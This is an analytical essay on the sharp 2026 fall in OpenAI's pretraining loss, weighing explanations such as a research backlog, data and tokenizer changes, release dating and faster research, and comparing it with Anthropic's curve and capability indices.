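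| Later models | Stayed on the new line until at least June 2026 | Stayed above the old line at the frontier, but rose far more slowly than a ratio of 4.3 implies | Too few so far |

The 2024 bend has the strongest support because it predicted later scores. METR's estimate could be tested the same way fairly soon. If the AECI keeps rising by 29 points a year rather than the earlier 15, a leading model in May 2027 will score about 7 points higher than it would at the old pace. Distinguishing a slope ratio of 1.9 from dprkay's 1.63 will take longer, because those two lines will be only about 2 points apart after six months.

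## The bend in pretraining loss in 2026

The ECI, the AECI and METR's time horizons all depend on tests that models pass or fail, whereas pretraining loss is the average error of a base model (one trained only to predict text) on text it has never seen. The loss has no pass mark, and any change in the model's predictions moves it a little. Current models are also far from predicting text perfectly, so the loss has not hit a ceiling as old benchmarks have. Pass/fail scoring therefore can't cause a bend in the loss, though the test text, the dates and the choice of models can still distort it. OpenAI's loss record, published on 22 November 2026, bends sharply early that year.

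### Log-perplexity

OpenAI reports the loss as log-perplexity. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, one takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*.

Suppose a text has two tokens, and a model gives the first a probability of 50% and the second 25%. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69 and 1.39, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.04. Perplexity is e^1.04, or 2.8, which means the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among 2.8 equally likely tokens. If a better model gives both tokens 50%, the log-perplexity falls to 0.69 and the perplexity to 2.

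OpenAI's chief scientist released the figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a post that treats prediction as equivalent to compression. In the example, an ideal code would store the first token in one bit and the second in two. With the better model, the code would store each token in one bit.

Loss has a floor above zero because some text, such as a random password or a programmer's arbitrary choice of name, can't be predicted. Under the usual power law, steady growth in compute removes the same proportion of the loss above that floor each year. If the floor were 0.50 and each year removed a tenth of the loss above it, a model at 0.90 would improve by 0.040 in the first year, 0.036 in the second and 0.032 in the third. Steady growth in compute should therefore produce a curve that flattens, but OpenAI's curve steepens.

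### Thirteen models and two lines

Pachocki gave the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 onwards, all measured on the same text from the company's codebase, which was kept out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists several of the values. The last column converts them into the typical probability of the correct token, e^(−loss).

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
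|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |

These small differences in loss compound across tokens, so a fall of 0.15 per token makes a given 100-token passage e^15, or about 3 million, times as probable. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, where the typical probability per token reaches about 50%. Such abilities could appear suddenly even if the loss fell smoothly. Du and colleagues reported a loss threshold of this kind for some benchmarks.

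Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a two-segment line to OpenAI's data for METR, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, a slope ratio of 7.1. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now puts the ratio between 4 and 10, depending on how one fits the trend. The choice of axis matters less, since plotting perplexity instead of its logarithm would lower the ratio by about a fifth at most because the values are close together.

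The average over the whole period is much milder than the later slope. If we date GPT-3.5 to the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and end with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, METR's two lines give

(3.25 years × 0.022) + (0.75 years × 0.156) = 0.07 + 0.12 = 0.19.

That is 0.047 a year over four years. The pace since February 2026 is 3.3 times this average, rather than 7.1 times.

The loss also fell unevenly over the period the first line covers. It fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, slightly more than METR's first line falls in more than three years, and then hardly moved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes how little separates GPT-4 from GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The record is closer to a fast fall, a long plateau and another fast fall than to a slow trend that sped up. If GPT-3.5 is dated to November 2022,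 the first fall was 0.27 a year, faster than in 2026. If GPT-3.5 was really a full year older than GPT-4, the rate was 0.08 a year, about half the 2026 pace. Two models are too few to estimate a rate reliably, but they make it doubtful that 0.022 a year was ever OpenAI's normal pace.

### Causes and their predictions

Several causes could have produced the fall in 2026, and they predict different things:

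| Cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Larger training runs | Plotted against training compute instead of date, old and new models lie on one curve |
| Stored-up improvements | New models lie below the old curve, but the gap stops growing once the backlog is used up |
| Faster research, perhaps with help from AI | The gap keeps growing with each new model |
| Training data that resemble the test text more closely | The loss bends on code and much less on other text |

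More than one of these explanations may be true, but compute alone seems the least likely. Tenobrus, a METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks much of the acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently rather than having more of it.

The role of AI is harder to judge. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that AI would contribute to those discoveries. Since Pachocki places these advances in the future, AI-made discoveries were probably not the main cause of the 2026 fall in loss. They could still have been one of several causes, and AI could have helped with the engineering.

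### Two years of progress at once

The catch-up explanation does not require a change in the pace of research. In *gw's Shortform*, a set of notes on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. gw dates Spud to about March 2026, close to METR's breakpoint. OpenAI could then have fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated improvements and used computing capacity it could not exploit before. gw estimates that five to six months separated Spud from the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for a largest-scale training run of three to four months.

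A short calculation supports this account. If *s* years of progress are stored up and then appear over a period of *e* years, along with the normal progress of that period,

apparent pace = underlying pace × (*s* + *e*) ÷ *e*.

If two years of stored progress appears over nine months of releases, along with the progress made in those months, the apparent pace is 2.75 ÷ 0.75, or 3.7 times the underlying pace. METR's 0.156 a year would then correspond to an underlying pace of 0.043, close to the four-year average of 0.047. Steady research could therefore have produced a fall as steep as the one in 2026 if two years of its results arrived late.

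Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scored about the same as GPT-5.5, which came out more than a year later. OpenAI could already train a model with a lower loss, but GPT-4.5 was large, and the company's next releases did not match it. Part of the plateau may therefore reflect a choice to release smaller base models rather than a stall in progress. The improvement up to GPT-5.5 also only regained an old level, at least as measured by loss, so on a chart of record lows the new progress would begin after GPT-5.5, in the spring of 2026.

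gw does not present the catch-up as established, only as the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out of its report. That seems right. The account relies on an executive's remark and on common belief about OpenAI's troubles, but it explains both the plateau and the timing of the bend, while faster research explains only the second. It doesn't rule out that research also sped up. A backlog can make a real acceleration look larger than it is.

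### The test text

OpenAI admits that it measured the loss on a small amount of text, but random error is still an unlikely cause of the bend. If the error on single tokens has a standard deviation of 2, the average over 100,000 independent tokens has a standard error of about 0.006. The true error is larger because tokens from the same file are not independent. However, OpenAI measured every model on the same text, so much of the error cancels out when we compare them.

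The kind of text used to test the models matters more. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. He objects that OpenAI tested its models on code and that developers now emphasize code more in training. A model with more code in its training data will predict code better even if it is no better at predicting anything else.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) addresses the same problem in separating improvements in data from improvements in model design. Patel and Han trained small models using combinations of public training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Because the training data varied, they considered loss on a fixed text an unfair comparison and scored the models on ten benchmarks instead. Better data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and better design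 as much as a 3.7-fold increase. They think data quality may matter less for large models. Even so, a change in OpenAI's training data is a plausible cause of part of the fall, and loss on one text can't distinguish a generally better model from one whose training data happened to suit the test.

Some evidence counts against Ord's objection. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on three mixtures of text (web, code and miscellaneous), all written after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly. But the models ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and larger models usually predict every kind of text better, so the correlation would probably be strong even if some models were relatively better at code. Losses on single datasets agreed less consistently,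 and OpenAI's record comes from a single codebase. The result makes it less likely that the bend exists only in code, but doesn't rule it out.

A change in how models divide text into tokens could have flattened the earlier line. OpenAI introduced a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published values don't correct for it. If the new tokenizer divided the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token would carry more text and be harder to predict, so a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. That increase would offset more than two years of progress at METR's earlier rate. Correcting for it would make the earlier line steeper and the slope ratio smaller, but the fall in 2026 would remain. Ivanov avoids the problem by using a version of the loss that doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

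### Dates and missing runs

A base model's loss is fixed when its pretraining ends, but the chart places each model at its release or evaluation date. If a company builds several products on one base model and releases them over two years, they will form a flat line even though they share a single pretraining run. This may explain part of OpenAI's plateau.

A shorter delay between pretraining and release would also steepen the later line. Suppose that OpenAI finished pretraining one model eight months before its release in February 2026, and another four months before its release in November. The releases would be nine months apart but reflect 13 months of pretraining progress, making the later slope 1.4 times too steep. Correcting for this would lower the ratio from 7.1 to about 4.9. Shorter delays can therefore explain part of the bend, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

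The internal model raises the same issue because it has no release date. Its loss is lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's, which suggests that the fall has continued, but its position on the time axis is not comparable with the others. METR's decision to leave it out is sensible.

The chart also omits runs that failed or that OpenAI never turned into a product. The plateau was real if OpenAI's abandoned models from 2024 and 2025 were no better than GPT-4, but if their losses were well below GPT-4's, pretraining was improving all along and the released models didn't show it. Selection can also distort the later years, because a company that trains more candidates and releases only the best one will seem to progress faster.

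### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss curve in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to Pachocki's proposal to use it as the basis for a limit on AI development.

Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but Techkoll reports that METR finds the change less clear than OpenAI's. METR suggests that this is partly because OpenAI's loss was relatively flat in the years before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The plateau makes OpenAI's earlier slope shallow, which raises the ratio of its 2026 slope to its earlier one.

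The two companies' loss values can't be compared directly because they come from different test texts. Repetitive code is easier to predict than an essay, so a model with a loss of 0.8 on one text may be weaker than a model with a loss of 1.5 on another. Different tokenizers also affect the values. Slope ratios are somewhat safer to compare, since a tokenizer's effect cancels out as long as the company keeps using it. But each text has its own loss floor, and a curve close to its floor flattens sooner. Mowshowitz argues that the path within one company's family of models matters most at first.

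Anthropic's curve suggests that the bend is not entirely specific to OpenAI, because a backlog at OpenAI would not lower Anthropic's loss. A shared cause, such as larger training runs or better methods, may have sped up pretraining at both companies, while a catch-up exaggerated the effect at OpenAI. That would explain the milder change at Anthropic, but this reading is tentative because that change is unclear.

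### What loss leaves out

GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica gives their ECI scores as 127 and 149, a gap of 22 points. The gap is about 18 points using the scores from the earlier comparison with GPT-5. Either gap is more than a year of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which takes place after pretraining. OpenAI (2025) reported that in developing o3 it increased both the compute for reinforcement learning and the amount of reasoning before an answer by another factor of ten. This training teaches a model to use a long chain of intermediate steps. Pretraining loss doesn't measure that skill, because it measures how well the base model predicts the next token of existing text. Pachocki acknowledges that written-out reasoning does not lower perplexity.

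Loss can also be high for reasons that have little to do with ability. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity and could still be arbitrarily capable.

To measure how much progress lower loss doesn't explain, Ivanov predicted the ECI scores of the 19 open-weight models from the base model's loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The open-weight frontier rose by 13.3 points a year, so about half of its pace came from something other than lower loss. Ivanov is unsure whether this share applies to the leading companies' closed models. The share at OpenAI must have been higher from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, since the loss barely changed.

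Capability and loss trends have bent at different times. Epoch AI found that capabilities began improving faster when reasoning models arrived in 2024, in the middle of OpenAI's plateau in loss. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of notes begun in 2024, nostalgebraist analyzes the companies separately and finds that OpenAI's ECI trend bent in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. When OpenAI's loss trend bent in February 2026, neither the ECI nor METR's capability index showed a matching break.

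Three METR researchers offered a possible explanation on 5 December, in a note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. They suggest that models differ both in their base model's loss and in how well they use additional output tokens. Improving either can raise benchmark scores, and the balance between the two kinds of improvement has varied across OpenAI's models. The ECI and METR's index let models use output tokens flexibly, so better use of them could have raised scores while the loss stayed flat. For scores to keep rising at the same rate in 2026, the gains from using more tokens would have had to slow as the gains from pretraining grew.

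Other explanations also fit. If the loss fell mainly because the training data came to resemble OpenAI's code, we wouldn't expect a general index to bend. Capability may also have accelerated without showing up in the indices, because nine months of noisy scores can hide all but a large bend. The lack of a break in the ECI is a reason not to treat a sevenfold acceleration in loss as a sevenfold acceleration in capability, but it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

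### Telling a catch-up from a lasting change

Later models will make it possible to test whether the 2026 fall was a catch-up. If it was, and the underlying pace is about 0.04 a year, the loss in November 2027 should be about 0.04 lower than a year earlier. If the new pace lasts, the loss should be about 0.16 lower. The gap between these predictions is far larger than the likely measurement error, provided OpenAI keeps the same test text and corrects for any new tokenizer. A model released early in 2027 would be less informative, because the backlog might not have run out.

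Continued fast progress would not completely settle the matter. If AI begins to speed up pretraining research in 2027, as Pachocki thinks possible, that acceleration could start just as the catch-up ends, and the chart would then show one unbroken line with two different causes.

Other data could help sooner. Raschka asks for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the fall in loss came from larger training runs. The dates when pretraining ended and the losses of abandoned models would show whether the plateau occurred in research or only in released models. Per-character losses on prose and unfamiliar code would test Ord's objection.

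The most direct evidence would come from repeating Patel and Han's experiment inside a company. OpenAI could train small models with its methods and data from each half-year since 2023, using the same amount of compute for each, and measure their loss on several texts. If improvements had been accumulating since 2024, the small models would show steady gains through 2024 and 2025, when the released models showed almost none. If research sped up instead, the gains from one half-year to the next would be larger in 2026 than in any earlier period.
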